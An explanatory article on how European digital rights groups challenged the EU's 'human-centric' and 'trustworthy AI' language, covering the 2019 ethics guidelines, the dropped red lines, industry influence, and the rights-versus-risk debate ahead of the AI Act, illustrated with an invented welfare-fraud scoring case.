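# Digital rights groups on "human-centric AI" and fundamental rights in EU AI policy

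## The EU's vocabulary and the groups that challenged it

Since 2018 the European Union (EU) has said that its policy on artificial intelligence (AI) aims for "human-centric" and "trustworthy" AI. Digital rights organisations, which campaign for privacy, free expression and equal treatment in the use of technology, soon disputed whether these words commit anyone to anything. A company or public authority can call its system human-centric without taking on any new duty to the people it affects, and the label gives those people no new right they could enforce in court.

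European Digital Rights (EDRi), Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and their allies have asked for binding law, outright bans on some uses of AI (called "red lines" in the debate) and remedies based on fundamental rights. Fundamental rights here means the rights in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, such as privacy, non-discrimination and the right to an effective remedy.

Some digital rights groups used the EU's vocabulary themselves. In its April 2019 commentary *Laying down the law on AI*, Access Now asked the EU's advisers for "human-centric recommendations" and warned that trustworthy AI must not end up as "an empty brand name". EDRi still used the official term in a December 2020 post titled *For a truly "Trustworthy AI," EU must protect rights and deliver benefits*. AlgorithmWatch, however, commented on a draft of the EU's ethics guidelines with members of a Swiss research task force and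 declared that trustworthy AI was "not an appropriate framework".

### Human-centric and trustworthy AI

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* give the fullest definition of both terms. The High-Level Expert Group on AI, an advisory body the Commission appointed in 2018, wrote the guidelines and presented the final text on 8 April 2019. In the glossary, the group described human-centric AI as an approach that makes human values central to how people develop, deploy, use and monitor AI systems. It said this should be done through respect for fundamental rights, including those in the EU Treaties and the Charter, which share a foundation in human dignity. The definition also covers the natural environment, other living beings and future generations.

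The glossary defines human-centric AI as AI that respects fundamental rights, so anyone who treats the phrase as a substitute for those rights misreads the definition. However, the definition does not assign the duty to respect them to any person or body.

The European Commission used the phrase more loosely in a policy paper of the same month, *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The paper calls AI "a tool that has to serve people" and says it should ultimately improve their well-being. The Commission also hoped that an ethical approach would give European AI companies a competitive advantage. Policymakers can add up well-being and competitiveness across a population, so a loss to one person may look acceptable if enough others gain. A right belongs to the individual and is meant to hold even when others would gain from overriding it. Access Now took the individual's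 side when it wrote that "potential societal benefit cannot simply justify individual harm".

Trustworthy AI has three components in the guidelines. It should be:

- lawful, respecting all applicable laws and regulations;
- ethical, respecting ethical principles and values;
- robust, both technically and with regard to its social environment.

Under these components the expert group set seven requirements: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability. Some of them overlap with Charter rights, most plainly privacy and non-discrimination, and accountability includes accessible redress for people harmed by a system. But the framework is voluntary, and its lawful component adds no duty because everyone must already obey existing law.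 Organisations can check whether they meet the requirements with an assessment list, which the expert group turned into a self-assessment checklist in July 2020.

AlgorithmWatch had found the draft guidelines inappropriate, but the Center for Democracy & Technology (2019), an American organisation, commended the expert group for "affirming a rights-based approach to governing AI" and for going further than a list of principles. The two judgements conflict less than they seem to, because the guidelines took their values from fundamental rights but gave nobody a new way to enforce them.

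### What makes a right enforceable

A right is enforceable only if someone owes the matching duty, such as the authority that decides on a benefit or the employer that screens job applicants. The duty must be definite enough for an outsider to tell whether the duty-holder has met it, as "give written reasons for every refusal" is and "treat people fairly" is not. A supervisor, such as a regulator or a court, needs the power to investigate, and the person wronged needs a remedy, such as a new decision, compensation or an order to stop. If any of these is missing, the right may still influence how people behave, but its holder depends on their goodwill.

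AlgorithmWatch applied a similar test to ethics guidelines around the world. Its *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory* counts a policy as binding if the body that issued it can sanction those who do not comply. The test is generous, since a company passes if people can take a violation to an ethics board or ombudsperson with at least the power to question the company's decision. *In the realm of paper tigers* (Haas and Gießler, 2020) reviewed the more than 160 documents in the inventory and found practical enforcement mechanisms in only ten. Most of the rest were voluntary commitments or general recommendations.

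Digital rights groups differed on how much voluntary guidelines could achieve. AlgorithmWatch granted that a public promise is "not meaningless", because employees, campaigners and academics can try to hold an organisation to it, but put the burden of proof on organisations that make such promises without setting up any means of enforcing them. Haas and Gießler also asked whether guidelines that nobody can apply or enforce might do more harm than having none. Access Now was more hopeful about the EU's guidelines, arguing that because their principles rest on Charter rights, it should be easier to move from voluntary adherence to regulation. The European Commission has since said that the guidelines informed its later steps towards AI legislation, which gives that hope some support but does not show how much protection was kept in the law.

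The Charter does not close the gap by itself either. *Article 51*, as reproduced by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), applies the Charter to the EU's institutions, bodies, offices and agencies, and to the member states "only when they are implementing Union law". FRA has also observed, in its guidance *Applying the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union*, that practitioners are often unsure whether the Charter applies in a given situation.

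Article 51 of the Charter does not mention private companies. Charter rights therefore apply to a firm that sells hiring software mainly through legislation, such as data protection or anti-discrimination law, that turns those rights into duties for the firm. This is why the groups have spent so much effort on the wording of EU statutes. The definition of human-centric AI mentions the Charter, but this is of little use to someone with a complaint against a company until legislators have created such duties.

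Article 52(1) also allows restrictions on most Charter rights, under conditions that FRA's *Article 52* sets out. A few rights, such as the prohibition of torture, allow no exception. A restriction must have a basis in law, leave the essence of the right intact, and be necessary and proportionate. It must also genuinely serve either an objective of general interest that the EU recognises or the need to protect the rights of others. A government can therefore interfere with privacy to fight crime or benefit fraud if it can show that the interference meets all these conditions.

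A rights-based approach to AI regulation starts from people's rights and imposes duties to respect them whatever the level of risk. It still involves weighing interests, but is distinctive in requiring whoever interferes with a right to justify doing so. A risk-based approach scales duties to the risk that a system is judged to pose, so a system in a low category may escape most of them. In *How the EU can achieve legally trustworthy AI*, the legal scholars Smuha et al. (2021) faulted the Commission's proposal for an AI Act because it did not appear to them to subject interferences with rights to demanding tests of necessity and proportionality, or to allocate responsibility consistently for the wrongs and harms of AI. Nathalie Smuha, the lead author, had earlier coordinated the expert group's work.

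### An invented case: the welfare office

Suppose a city's welfare office buys software that scores every claimant from 0 to 100 for the likelihood of fraud. The office suspends payments to anyone who scores above 80 until an official examines the file. Ana, an honest claimant, scores 86. She has moved three times in two years because her leases were short, and the software counts frequent moves as a sign of fraud. Her payments stop in March, and the official will not reach her file until June.

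If the office has only signed up to an ethical guideline, Ana can point out that it promised fairness and transparency, and she can write to the newspapers. A conscientious office may apologise and look at her file sooner. If its staff had worked through an assessment list properly, they might even have noticed the problem with addresses before switching the system on. But no outside body has to examine her complaint, and the office breaks no rule by leaving her in the queue.

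A law might class benefit scoring as high-risk and permit it only under specific duties. The provider, the company that developed the software, would have to test it for bias. The deployer, here the welfare office, would have to let a trained official oversee its use. A regulator could fine either of them or take the software out of service. This may do more good overall than any lawsuit, since a proper test could remove the error for thousands of claimants, including those who would never complain. Ana's position is less certain, because the duties are owed to the regulator, which might act next year or not at all, and any fine would go to the treasury. If the legislator put benefit scoring in a lower category, even these duties would not apply.

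If Ana has an enforceable right, she can demand the reasons for the suspension and challenge it in court. The office must then show that stopping her income because of a score has a legal basis and is necessary and proportionate. If it fails, the court can order it to pay what it withheld. Whether she can rely on the Charter depends on Article 51. Welfare benefits are largely a national matter, but the office processes personal data, which EU law governs, and that may bring her case under the Charter. Otherwise she would have to rely on national law.

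| | Ethical guideline | Risk-based duty | Enforceable right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty-holder | The office, if it signed up | The software company and the office | The office |
| Duty | Fairness and transparency in general terms | Testing for bias, human oversight | Reasons for the decision; a justified limit on her rights |
| Supervisor | The office itself | A regulator | A court |
| What Ana can obtain | Perhaps an apology or an earlier review | A corrected system, possibly too late for her | A new decision and the missing payments |

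The right has weaknesses too. Ana must first learn that a score exists, then find a lawyer, and she will probably have gone months without income before a judge hears her. Even if she wins back her own payments, the scoring may continue, since a court could well accept fraud prevention as an objective of general interest. A red line would avoid these problems by forbidding the office to score claimants, but the office would then miss whatever real fraud the software would have found. A single statute can combine bans, duties for providers and a right to complain, and much of the later argument over the AI Act was about how much to rely on each.

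### The organisations

According to *Our Network*, the EDRi network brings together more than 50 non-governmental organisations with experts, advocates and academics. Full members must be not-for-profit and independent of commercial, industrial and political interests, and they have an equal voice in the network's political positions. Its Brussels office follows EU policy for them. In the dispute, EDRi has stated common demands and brought organisations together behind them. In June 2020, in a text that the civil liberties group Statewatch republished as *Can the EU make AI "trustworthy"?*, EDRi wrote that trustworthy AI seemed "a far way off" while governments and industry were already building AI into their decisions. EDRi now worries that existing protection will shrink, and in its annual report, EDRi (2026) described a "deregulation agenda" looming over Europe.

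Access Now is a member of EDRi but works worldwide. It began in 2009 as an emergency team of technologists who helped people in Iran get back online during that year's election. According to its website, it has more than 130 staff, runs a round-the-clock digital security helpline for activists and journalists, and organises RightsCon, a large conference on human rights and technology. It has both participated in EU AI policy, through a staff member who helped write the guidelines, and criticised it.

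AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit organisation based in Berlin and Zurich, is not on EDRi's list of members, so the network's statements should not be read as AlgorithmWatch's own. It combines scientific studies, investigative journalism and policy analysis with campaigning. AlgorithmWatch's *Our Approach* names social benefits, work, education and policing as areas where people who believe an algorithm has harmed them must have access to justice, a demand that would cover Ana's case.

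Two consumer bodies were important allies in 2019. BEUC, the European Consumer Organisation, represents national consumer associations in Brussels, and ANEC represents consumers when technical standards are set. They joined Access Now in a press release on the day the guidelines came out, BEUC's *AI ethic guidance a first step* (2019), in which Ursula Pachl of BEUC objected that "ethics are not enforceable protections." The three organisations asked the Commission to map existing law that applies to AI and identify its gaps; update the rules on safety, liability, consumer protection and data protection; review enforcement, including redress; and create new consumer rights to transparency, fairness and accountability. In its own commentary, Access Now added to these requests red lines and enforceable assessments of AI's effects on human rights.

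All three had seats in the expert group, held by Fanny Hidvégi for Access Now, Pachl for BEUC and Chiara Giovannini for ANEC. EDRi and AlgorithmWatch had none. The press release therefore came from organisations inside the group, and its signatories supported the guidelines but insisted that they could only be a first step.

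## The 2019 ethics guidelines

When the European Commission set up the expert group in June 2018, it asked for two documents: ethics guidelines for people who develop and use AI, and recommendations to governments on policy and investment. *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019) describes how the group's 52 members wrote the guidelines. They met nine times in nine months, and some criticised the deadline as too short. Smuha coordinated the group and so knew the process first-hand, but also had a reason to defend it.

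The group published a draft on 18 December 2018 and received more than 500 comments in a six-week consultation. Some commenters complained that the draft blurred ethics and law. It gave trustworthy AI only two components, and the first, "ethical purpose", combined legal duties with ethical principles. A small legal task force reviewed the text, and the final version of 8 April 2019 listed "lawful" and "ethical" separately. Other commenters asked what to do when principles conflict, so the group added a section on trade-offs.

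The definition of human-centric AI also changed. The draft glossary made human values the primary consideration and citizens' well-being the goal, but did not mention fundamental rights, although the draft had a chapter on them. The final glossary added fundamental rights to the definition, bringing it closer to what the digital rights groups wanted.

### The missing red lines

Two members were responsible for defining red lines: Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando. They organised several workshops and drew up a list of AI uses that Europe should rule out. According to Metzinger, industry representatives then pushed to remove the term "red lines" from the whole document. Klöver and Fanta reported on the process in *No red lines*, which they wrote for the German news site netzpolitik.org and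 which AlgorithmWatch republished in English.

Ursula Pachl of BEUC gave the journalists a similar account and named Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of Digitaleurope, as the person who made sure the term disappeared. Digitaleurope is a lobby association whose members include Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment. The account therefore rests on two members of the group, both of whom wanted stricter rules.

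Neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" appears in the public draft by the expert group (AI HLEG), *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018). The article could be read as saying that this draft contained red lines and the final version dropped them, but any deletion must have happened in internal versions, either before December 2018 or between the two publications. The argument over wording continued late into the process. Häggström (2019), who worked with Metzinger on some passages towards the end, wrote that their efforts did not make it into the final text.

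The subjects themselves survived. All four uses that Klöver and Fanta list as proposed red lines turn up in the December draft, in a chapter on "critical concerns":

| Proposed red line | Treatment in the December 2018 draft |
|---|---|
| Research on autonomous weapons | Raises "fundamental ethical concerns"; the group supports the European Parliament's call for a binding position, but notes that such weapons can reduce collateral damage |
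| Citizen scoring | Endangers freedom and autonomy, especially when disproportionate; scoring in a limited domain calls for transparency and ideally an opt-out |
| Automated identification, for example by face recognition | Raises strong concerns unless existing law or core values clearly justify it; sometimes desirable, for example against fraud |
| AI systems that hide what they are | Developers and deployers should make sure people know, or can find out, that they are dealing with a machine |

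The group admitted that it had not agreed on how serious these concerns were and warned that it might shorten the list. Yet an earlier passage of the AI HLEG draft states that citizens "should never be subject to systematic scoring by government", which is effectively a red line. By that standard, the welfare office in Ana's case should stop scoring claimants, whereas the chapter on concerns would allow it to continue if it explained the procedure and, ideally, let people opt out.

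Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that the final document no longer contained any non-negotiable ethical principles. The passages that Smuha quotes from it do not quite support this. The group wrote that certain rights and principles, such as human dignity, "are absolute and cannot be subject to a balancing exercise", and that where no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, the system "should not proceed in that form". Metzinger was right, however, that the group had given up red lines, or bans on particular uses. A ban would leave the developer nothing to judge, whereas under the final text the developer has to decide whether a particular system offends human dignity, and may judge leniently.

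### Industry's share of the seats

Klöver and Fanta counted 23 members from companies, or 26 including lobby associations, which is half of the group's 52 members. They also counted four ethics experts and ten organisations working on consumer protection and civil rights. Access Now went further and wrote that the Commission had appointed "a majority of business representatives".

Klöver and Fanta's count of half falls short of a majority, and the affiliations printed in the December draft suggest that the share from business was slightly smaller. Of the 51 people listed, 15, including the chair, came from companies and five from business associations. Two investors and a consultant bring the total to 23, or 45%. Klöver and Fanta do not name the people they counted, and some members are hard to classify, such as those from applied research institutes.

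Industry was still by far the largest bloc, and Pachl pointed out that some firms were represented in more than one way. SAP had its own AI expert in the group, was one of the companies Digitaleurope represented, and had the group's chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, on its supervisory board. The group had no academic expert on data protection.

Smuha replied that the group adopted its text by consensus, so no members could impose their views on the others. Any member could have attached a dissenting opinion, but none did. Metzinger signed as well. In his op-ed, excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he called the result a compromise he was not proud of, but also the best text in the world on the subject.

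The consensus rule is a weaker safeguard than Smuha suggests. It stops a bloc from forcing a sentence into the text, but it also makes blocking a sentence easier, because opponents only have to withhold their agreement. The rules allowed a vote if consensus failed. However, if Klöver and Fanta's count is right, supporters of red lines could not have won a simple majority without some industry votes.

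On other questions the members did not split according to who employed them. A passage on long-term risks, including AI systems that might become conscious, was cut to a footnote after two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to leave the group over it. Bergmann, who came from industry, had helped draft the red lines. The case that industry had decisive influence is therefore strongest for the red lines and much weaker for the guidelines as a whole.

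### Access Now's support and its conditions

Fanny Hidvégi, Access Now's member of the expert group, and her colleague Daniel Leufer wrote Access Now's April 2019 commentary on the guidelines. The organisation supported the guidelines' values and objectives. Hidvégi and Leufer argued that any ethics guidelines face two difficulties: people disagree about ethics, and nobody has to comply. They thought the group had dealt well with the first by deriving its four principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability) from human rights, which already have developed standards and institutions. They expected the same grounding to help with the second by making it easier to move to regulation.

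Hidvégi and Leufer mainly objected that the guidelines "entirely omit the legal component". The expert group states that trustworthy AI must be lawful but says little about what the law requires, and it looks to ethics for guidance where the law lags behind technology. Hidvégi and Leufer wanted human rights to fill that gap. They argued that people can write off a breach of ethics as "collateral damage" but must respect human rights in all circumstances. This slightly overstates the contrast, since governments may limit most Charter rights. However, they must justify those limits, and voluntary principles require no such justification.

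They also wanted to change the order of work. The expert group had warned organisations not to treat its assessment list as a series of boxes to tick. Access Now answered that open ethical reflection has its place only after an organisation has ticked every box for legal and human rights compliance. It made two further criticisms:

- The guidelines ignored the advertising business model of large technology companies. These companies blame "hacks" or "bugs" for harmful uses of their algorithms, although the features that make the algorithms profitable also invite abuse.
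- Civil society organisations would need more resources, and possibly money, to take part in testing the assessment list.

Smuha called complaints about the guidelines' voluntary nature "misplaced or, at the very least, wrongly addressed", because the Commission had asked for non-binding guidelines and expert groups cannot make law. This is a fair defence of the group, but Access Now had addressed its demands for legislation and enforcement to the Commission, which can propose laws.

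The group's second document, the *Policy and Investment Recommendations*, followed on 26 June 2019. Pachl and Bonefeld-Dahl, who had disagreed over red lines, shared responsibility for drafting it. This time the group called for a ban on mass-scale citizen scoring, stronger limits on the use of biometrics and specific criteria for red lines. Access Now applauded these points but complained that the overriding aim was "maximum uptake of AI" in the public and private sectors as soon as possible. Hidvégi said Europe needed clear safeguards, red lines and enforcement instead of more AI in every sector. Access Now, which in April had hoped to give trustworthy AI legal backing, was now asking for concrete policies "instead of the promotion of so-called 'trustworthy AI'".

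### AlgorithmWatch's rejection of the framework

AlgorithmWatch had already rejected the concept of trustworthy AI, which Access Now was still trying to complete, calling it "not an appropriate framework" in its comment on the December draft. In *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'*, Freiman (2022) attributes the comment to six authors, beginning with Gießler and Spielkamp, and cites it among criticisms that the expert group worked under pressure and without enough time to deliberate. Smuha conceded that the timetable was very short, but thought speed was essential because the technology and the reports of its misuse were moving quickly.

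Critics of trustworthy AI have made three claims that are easy to confuse: that machines cannot be trustworthy, that trust is the wrong goal, and that voluntary ethics delays legislation. Someone can accept any one of them and reject the other two.

### Can a machine be trustworthy?

Metzinger called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" because only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. Freiman traces this objection to philosophers' distinction between trust and reliance. A person can feel betrayed by a trusted friend, but is merely disappointed when a lift breaks down. On this view, to trust people is to expect goodwill from them, or to expect that they will feel bound because others count on them. Software has no goodwill and cannot feel bound. The philosopher Mark Ryan, whose argument Freiman summarises, also considers a third kind of trust, a calculation that something will probably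 work, and concludes that this is only reliance. Ryan would therefore speak of "reliable AI".

Calling an AI system "trustworthy" affects whom people blame when it fails. If officials describe a fraud-scoring system this way and it fails, they may blame the system itself, and the company that built it and the office that used it may escape responsibility. Freiman regards this as the main danger of the term.

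According to Smuha, the expert group responded by adding a paragraph to the final version explaining that trustworthiness concerns the technology and all the people and processes around an AI system throughout its life. The Center for Democracy & Technology, which commended the draft as rights-based, had asked for something similar in the consultation, arguing that even a robust and ethically designed system will not be trustworthy if it carries out the decisions of an untrustworthy institution. Other scholars defend the ordinary use of the word "trust". Freiman reports that Braun, Bleher and Hummel point out that people trust prostheses, guide dogs and institutions, none of which is human.

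The added paragraph answers Metzinger's point about language, but it makes trustworthiness much harder to establish. An organisation cannot show that its AI is trustworthy by testing the software alone, because someone also has to judge the organisation. Metzinger raised the same problem when he warned that good, robust AI would make an unethical government or company more effective at behaving unethically.

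Even some of the group's disappointed ethicists were encouraged that the Commission had kept trustworthiness as an ideal in its 2020 White Paper on AI. They wrote in Der Tagesspiegel that this tied the paper at least indirectly to ethics.

### Is trust the right goal?

The expert group wanted people to trust AI partly so that they would use it. It wrote in the draft that without trustworthy AI, "uptake by citizens and consumers might be hindered". The Center for Democracy & Technology objected that the draft presented explanations and audits as ways to help laypeople accept the technology, when most people have no real choice about dealing with an AI system. It argued that transparency should mainly help them appeal and obtain redress when the system gets something wrong. The Center also asked the group to say more about the right to an effective remedy, and cautioned that truly trustworthy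 AI was still hypothetical in many applications because researchers were far from solving the problem of bias.

An explanation that shows Ana where the error in her score lies would be better for her than one that persuades her to accept the score. Freiman, drawing on Braun and colleagues, adds that distrust can be useful to society because it draws attention to problems and forces people to negotiate over them. Trust is still desirable when a benefits system deserves it. The objection is to seeking people's trust before giving them a way to contest decisions.

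The Center for Data Innovation, a research institute that promotes data-driven innovation, objected from the opposite direction in its *Recommendations to the EU High Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). ITIF, the think tank to which the institute belongs, summarised its five objections to the draft, which included an overall negative tone towards AI, the portrayal of AI as requiring ethical trade-offs, and principles such as transparency and explainability that the institute said would limit AI's development. The institute also denied that European ethics rules would win European companies a larger share of the world market.

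This last objection challenges the Commission's claim that an ethical approach is a competitive advantage. If the Center for Data Innovation is right, European companies will sometimes lose business because of rights protections, and policymakers will have to decide how much of that loss to accept. The center wanted the EU to lead in adopting AI, whereas Access Now wanted safeguards settled first, and calling AI "trustworthy" could not resolve that disagreement.

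### Ethics washing and delay

Critics call it "ethics washing" when a company or government adopts ethical principles to avoid binding regulation. Metzinger applied the term to the guidelines in his op-ed and told Klöver and Fanta that companies keep ethical debates going to delay or prevent laws. Freiman records that Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, another member of the group, later wrote that its few ethicists had been "nothing but a fig leaf".

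According to Klöver and Fanta, the group paused its discussion of legislation in November 2018 because members feared that the guidelines would not be ready in time. This is some evidence of delay, and the pause suited Digitaleurope, which saw little need for stricter laws. But the tight deadline explains the pause well enough, so it does not show that anyone intended to delay legislation.

Smuha rejected the charge. Many EU laws already applied to AI, the Commission had never declared a moratorium on new ones, and the guidelines state that they are not meant to replace or deter regulation. In its June recommendations, the same group asked the EU to explore binding rules for the "critical concerns" and to consider making traceability, audits and advance oversight compulsory for systems that could significantly affect people's lives. Ursula von der Leyen, the incoming Commission president,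 promised to propose legislation within her first 100 days.

The guidelines did not prevent a law, since the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, but it is harder to say whether they delayed one. Access Now held that the guidelines were a useful first step and that people would remain unprotected until the next step was taken. That criticism holds whether or not the guidelines caused a delay, and whatever the motives of the companies involved.

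### Is the term empty?

Access Now had feared that trustworthy AI would become an empty name. *How empty is Trustworthy AI?* (Stamboliev and Christiaens, 2024) examines the wording of the guidelines using the political theorist Ernesto Laclau's idea of an "empty signifier", a word whose meaning people leave open so that groups with conflicting demands can rally behind it. Such a word is vague but not meaningless, and its vagueness holds the coalition together. "Sustainability" is an example, because supporters of green growth and people who want the economy to shrink can both campaign for it.

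Stamboliev and Christiaens find that trustworthy AI works in this way. Legal experts can read it as a demand for lawful AI, ethicists as a demand for ethical AI, and companies as a demand for robust AI. They regard the coalition as a political achievement, but an unequal one in which industry has the upper hand, and they give three reasons:

- The guidelines take the spread of AI for granted, so that ethics mostly deals with harm afterwards, like a fire extinguisher.
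- The section on tensions covers only conflicts between ethical principles. When a company screens job applicants with software that disadvantages women, however, fairness conflicts with the wish to save money.
- The assessment list addresses a "you" who can only be a manager or owner, so companies largely assess themselves.

The third reason is the most convincing because anyone can check it against the questions on the list. Stamboliev and Christiaens take the first too far when they add that the guidelines rule out asking whether to pursue an AI project at all. The expert group told developers not to proceed "in that form" where no acceptable trade-off exists, though this wording leaves them free to try another version. Stamboliev and Christiaens also acknowledge that treating ethics and industry as separate camps is a simplification.

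The term "human-centric AI" excludes some systems, since one that nobody can oversee or that discriminates openly would fail the seven requirements. It helps much less when people who all accept the requirements disagree about a particular case. The company that built the welfare office's software could point to its technical accuracy, the office could point to the official who will review Ana's file in June, and Ana could point to the unfairness of counting her short leases against her. Each would be citing one of the seven requirements, and the guidelines give nobody the authority to decide between them.

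## The 2020–2021 debate: should AI law start from rights or from risks?

Von der Leyen had promised legislation, but on 19 February 2020 the Commission published a consultation document instead. The *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) set out options for a law and invited comments. The Commission wanted to promote the uptake of AI and address the risks of certain uses. It linked these aims by calling trustworthiness "a prerequisite for its uptake", and it strongly supported a human-centric approach. It also hoped to attract more than €20 billion a year in AI investment over the following decade.

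### Which systems would count as high-risk

The Commission chose a risk-based approach to avoid placing a disproportionate burden on companies, especially small ones. New duties would in principle apply only to high-risk applications, and an application would have to meet two criteria:

- It belongs to a sector where significant risks generally arise. The law would contain a complete list of these sectors. The Commission's examples were healthcare, transport, energy and parts of the public sector, which could include border control, the courts and social security.
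- The particular use is likely to create significant risks, for instance because it affects someone's legal rights, could injure people or has effects they cannot reasonably avoid.

Healthcare would be on the list, for example, but a fault in a hospital's appointment software would not normally justify new rules.

Some uses would be high-risk in any sector. These included recruitment, decisions affecting workers' rights, and remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance by features such as their faces). High-risk applications would have to meet requirements on training data, record-keeping, information, accuracy and human oversight. Existing law, including data protection and anti-discrimination law, would continue to cover everything else.

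The welfare office's software in Ana's case would probably meet both criteria, since the Commission mentioned social security, and suspending someone's income has legal effects. A private landlord who used similar software to reject tenants might avoid the new duties, because housing was not among the Commission's examples.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, thought this test was too narrow. In a June 2020 opinion, it proposed treating the sector only as a sign that someone should assess the system (EDPS, 2020). It also asked the Commission to consider effects on society as a whole, such as increased surveillance and damage to the democratic process.

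### EDRi's "truly 'human-centric'" law

EDRi answered the consultation on 4 June 2020. In its summary of the answer, EDRi asked for a "truly 'human-centric'" proposal, which would make safety, equality, privacy and fundamental rights the primary factors in deciding whether to promote or invest in AI at all. EDRi objected that the Commission had instead started from the economic benefits of AI.

The Commission had attached the phrase "human-centric" to a plan for more AI, and EDRi reclaimed it as a standard for judging whether the plan should go ahead. EDRi was more critical of the word "trustworthy". It asked in its paper's title whether the EU could make AI trustworthy, and answered "No – but they can make it just".

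Sarah Chander, a policy adviser at EDRi, set out the demands in full after consulting 28 organisations. Chander (2020), in *Recommendations for a Fundamental Rights-based Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, called for a ban on at least these uses:

- indiscriminate biometric surveillance in public spaces;
- AI that alone determines access to essential public services;
- AI that claims to identify emotions, behaviour or sensitive traits in the delivery of essential services;
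- predictive policing;
- AI at borders or in tests on marginalised groups;
- autonomous lethal weapons and other systems that select targets for lethal force;
- general-purpose scoring of citizens.

The second ban would help Ana, whose payments stop automatically when her score passes 80. If an official made the decision and used the score as one piece of evidence, the office could probably keep the software.

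EDRi also wanted the law to address collective harm. Predictive policing software may send more and more patrols to one neighbourhood, and the EDPS pointed out that anti-discrimination law is hard to apply in such cases because no specific individual has suffered discrimination. EDRi's demand does not follow easily from individual rights, but risk regulation can meet it well because risk regulators are used to adding up effects across a population.

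Chander suggested involving national parliaments and "citizen boards" in decisions about public-sector AI for democratic oversight, but acknowledged that finding effective methods needed more research. Authorities would also have to consult marginalised groups and publish statistics on the systems they used.

Finally, Chander wanted every system to have a public human rights impact assessment, with no exemption for particular sectors or small companies. But she recommended a narrow definition of AI that left out "mundane and simplistic applications". Such a definition is also a threshold, and it could exclude simple software that does serious harm. EDRi rejected the Commission's division into high and low risk, especially the use of sectors to draw the line, but it did not reject all grading of systems, since Chander wanted regulation to reflect "levels of harm".

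### Access Now's case for "rights, not risks"

Access Now accused the Commission of "a complete reversal of priorities". In its submission to the consultation, Access Now (2020) complained that the EU wanted more AI and was therefore willing to make some effort to ensure it was trustworthy. In *Trust and excellence*, a post on the same consultation, the group joined AlgorithmWatch in calling for public registers, because people cannot contest a system they do not know about.

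The fullest version of its argument followed in early 2021, a few months before the Commission proposed the AI Act. Access Now's *The EU should regulate AI on the basis of rights, not risks* rests on four premises:

1. Fundamental rights are "non-negotiable", and nobody may balance them against companies' interests.
2. Companies that assess their own systems gain by understating the risks, because they want to bring products to market.
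3. Dangerous systems that someone wrongly classifies as low-risk escape proper oversight.
4. Some uses undermine rights in ways that no safeguard can repair.

Access Now concluded that the law should require a human rights impact assessment for every AI system, in both the public and private sectors. Anyone who wanted to develop or deploy a system would have to show that it did not violate human rights. The law should also ban uses incompatible with those rights. Risk would be considered only after the assessment, to choose safeguards that fit its findings.

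### Are rights non-negotiable?

Taken literally, the first premise is false for most rights, because Article 52(1) of the Charter allows proportionate restrictions. It holds only for absolute rights and for the essence of every right. The EDPS thought live facial recognition might interfere deeply enough to call the essence of some rights into question. The premise is therefore strongest for mass surveillance and weaker for uses such as software that ranks job applications. The Charter also gives company interests some legal weight by protecting the freedom to conduct a business.

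Elsewhere, the groups accepted limits on rights. In its 2020 submission, Access Now recommended necessity and proportionality as the standard for public-sector assessments. In a January 2021 joint letter calling for red lines, EDRi (2021) and its allies asked that new technologies not "unduly" restrict rights, wording that leaves room for justified restrictions.

The premise is easier to defend if it is about who does the weighing and what they weigh. A company assessing risk may ask whether the expected harm is small enough to proceed. A court asks whether the interference meets the conditions in Article 52(1), and the company's wish to sell its product does not show that those conditions are met.

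### Who should assess which systems?

The premise about self-interest is plausible. Access Now could point to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, under which organisations themselves judge whether their plans are risky enough to require an impact assessment. Access Now called this a significant loophole. The Commission's sector list would have taken part of the decision away from companies, but someone would still have had to judge each use. *The European Union's AI Act*, a later study of the finished law, similarly concluded that many key provisions leave critical regulatory tasks largely to providers without adequate oversight.

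The same self-interest could also undermine Access Now's own remedy, because a developer who would understate a system's risk may also write a flattering human rights assessment. In 2020 Access Now proposed that affected people should be able to contest the assessment's result. In 2021 it asked for independent experts and regulators to make the assessment, before a system's launch and regularly afterwards. Independent assessment addresses the conflict of interest much better, but it is also the most expensive option.

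Access Now's phrase "proper oversight" needs some qualification. A system misclassified as low-risk would still have been subject to data protection, consumer and equality law, but it would have escaped all the new duties. The EDPS criticised this as an "all or nothing" approach.

Assessing everything would avoid that sudden drop but take a great deal of work. Suppose a city runs 100 systems and a full assessment takes ten working days. Assessing them all would take one person 1,000 working days, or more than four years. If staff instead spent half a day screening each system and fully assessed only the ten most worrying, the work would take 150 days, but the screening would itself be a risk classification. Hoffmann, in *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, a policy brief for the think tank cep, argued that confining mandatory duties to high-risk applications avoids the negative effects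 of strict regulation. Access Now replied to such worries in part by proposing national centres of expertise to help small companies. It also noted that an assessment might find no risk to mitigate.

The EDPS suggested a less demanding way to protect people from misclassification. All AI would be subject to some basic safeguards, such as documentation, transparency about a system's purpose, and means of redress. If officials put a harmful system in the wrong category, the people affected would at least have some information and a way to complain.

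The EDPS also agreed with Access Now that safeguards cannot make every use acceptable, and wanted the law to forbid some uses from the outset. A risk-based law, too, can ban uses that legislators consider too risky. But if they ban face recognition because it makes too many mistakes, better software weakens the case for the ban. Access Now opposed mass surveillance "no matter how efficient, cost effective or accurate" it might become.

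### The GDPR as a model

Access Now wanted the AI law to follow the example of the GDPR, which it described as a rights-based law. The GDPR gives people rights over their data and requires organisations to protect those rights. Access Now said that risk assessment appears only in specific provisions of the GDPR, and quoted the EU's data protection authorities as saying that organisations should respect people's rights "regardless of the level of the risks".

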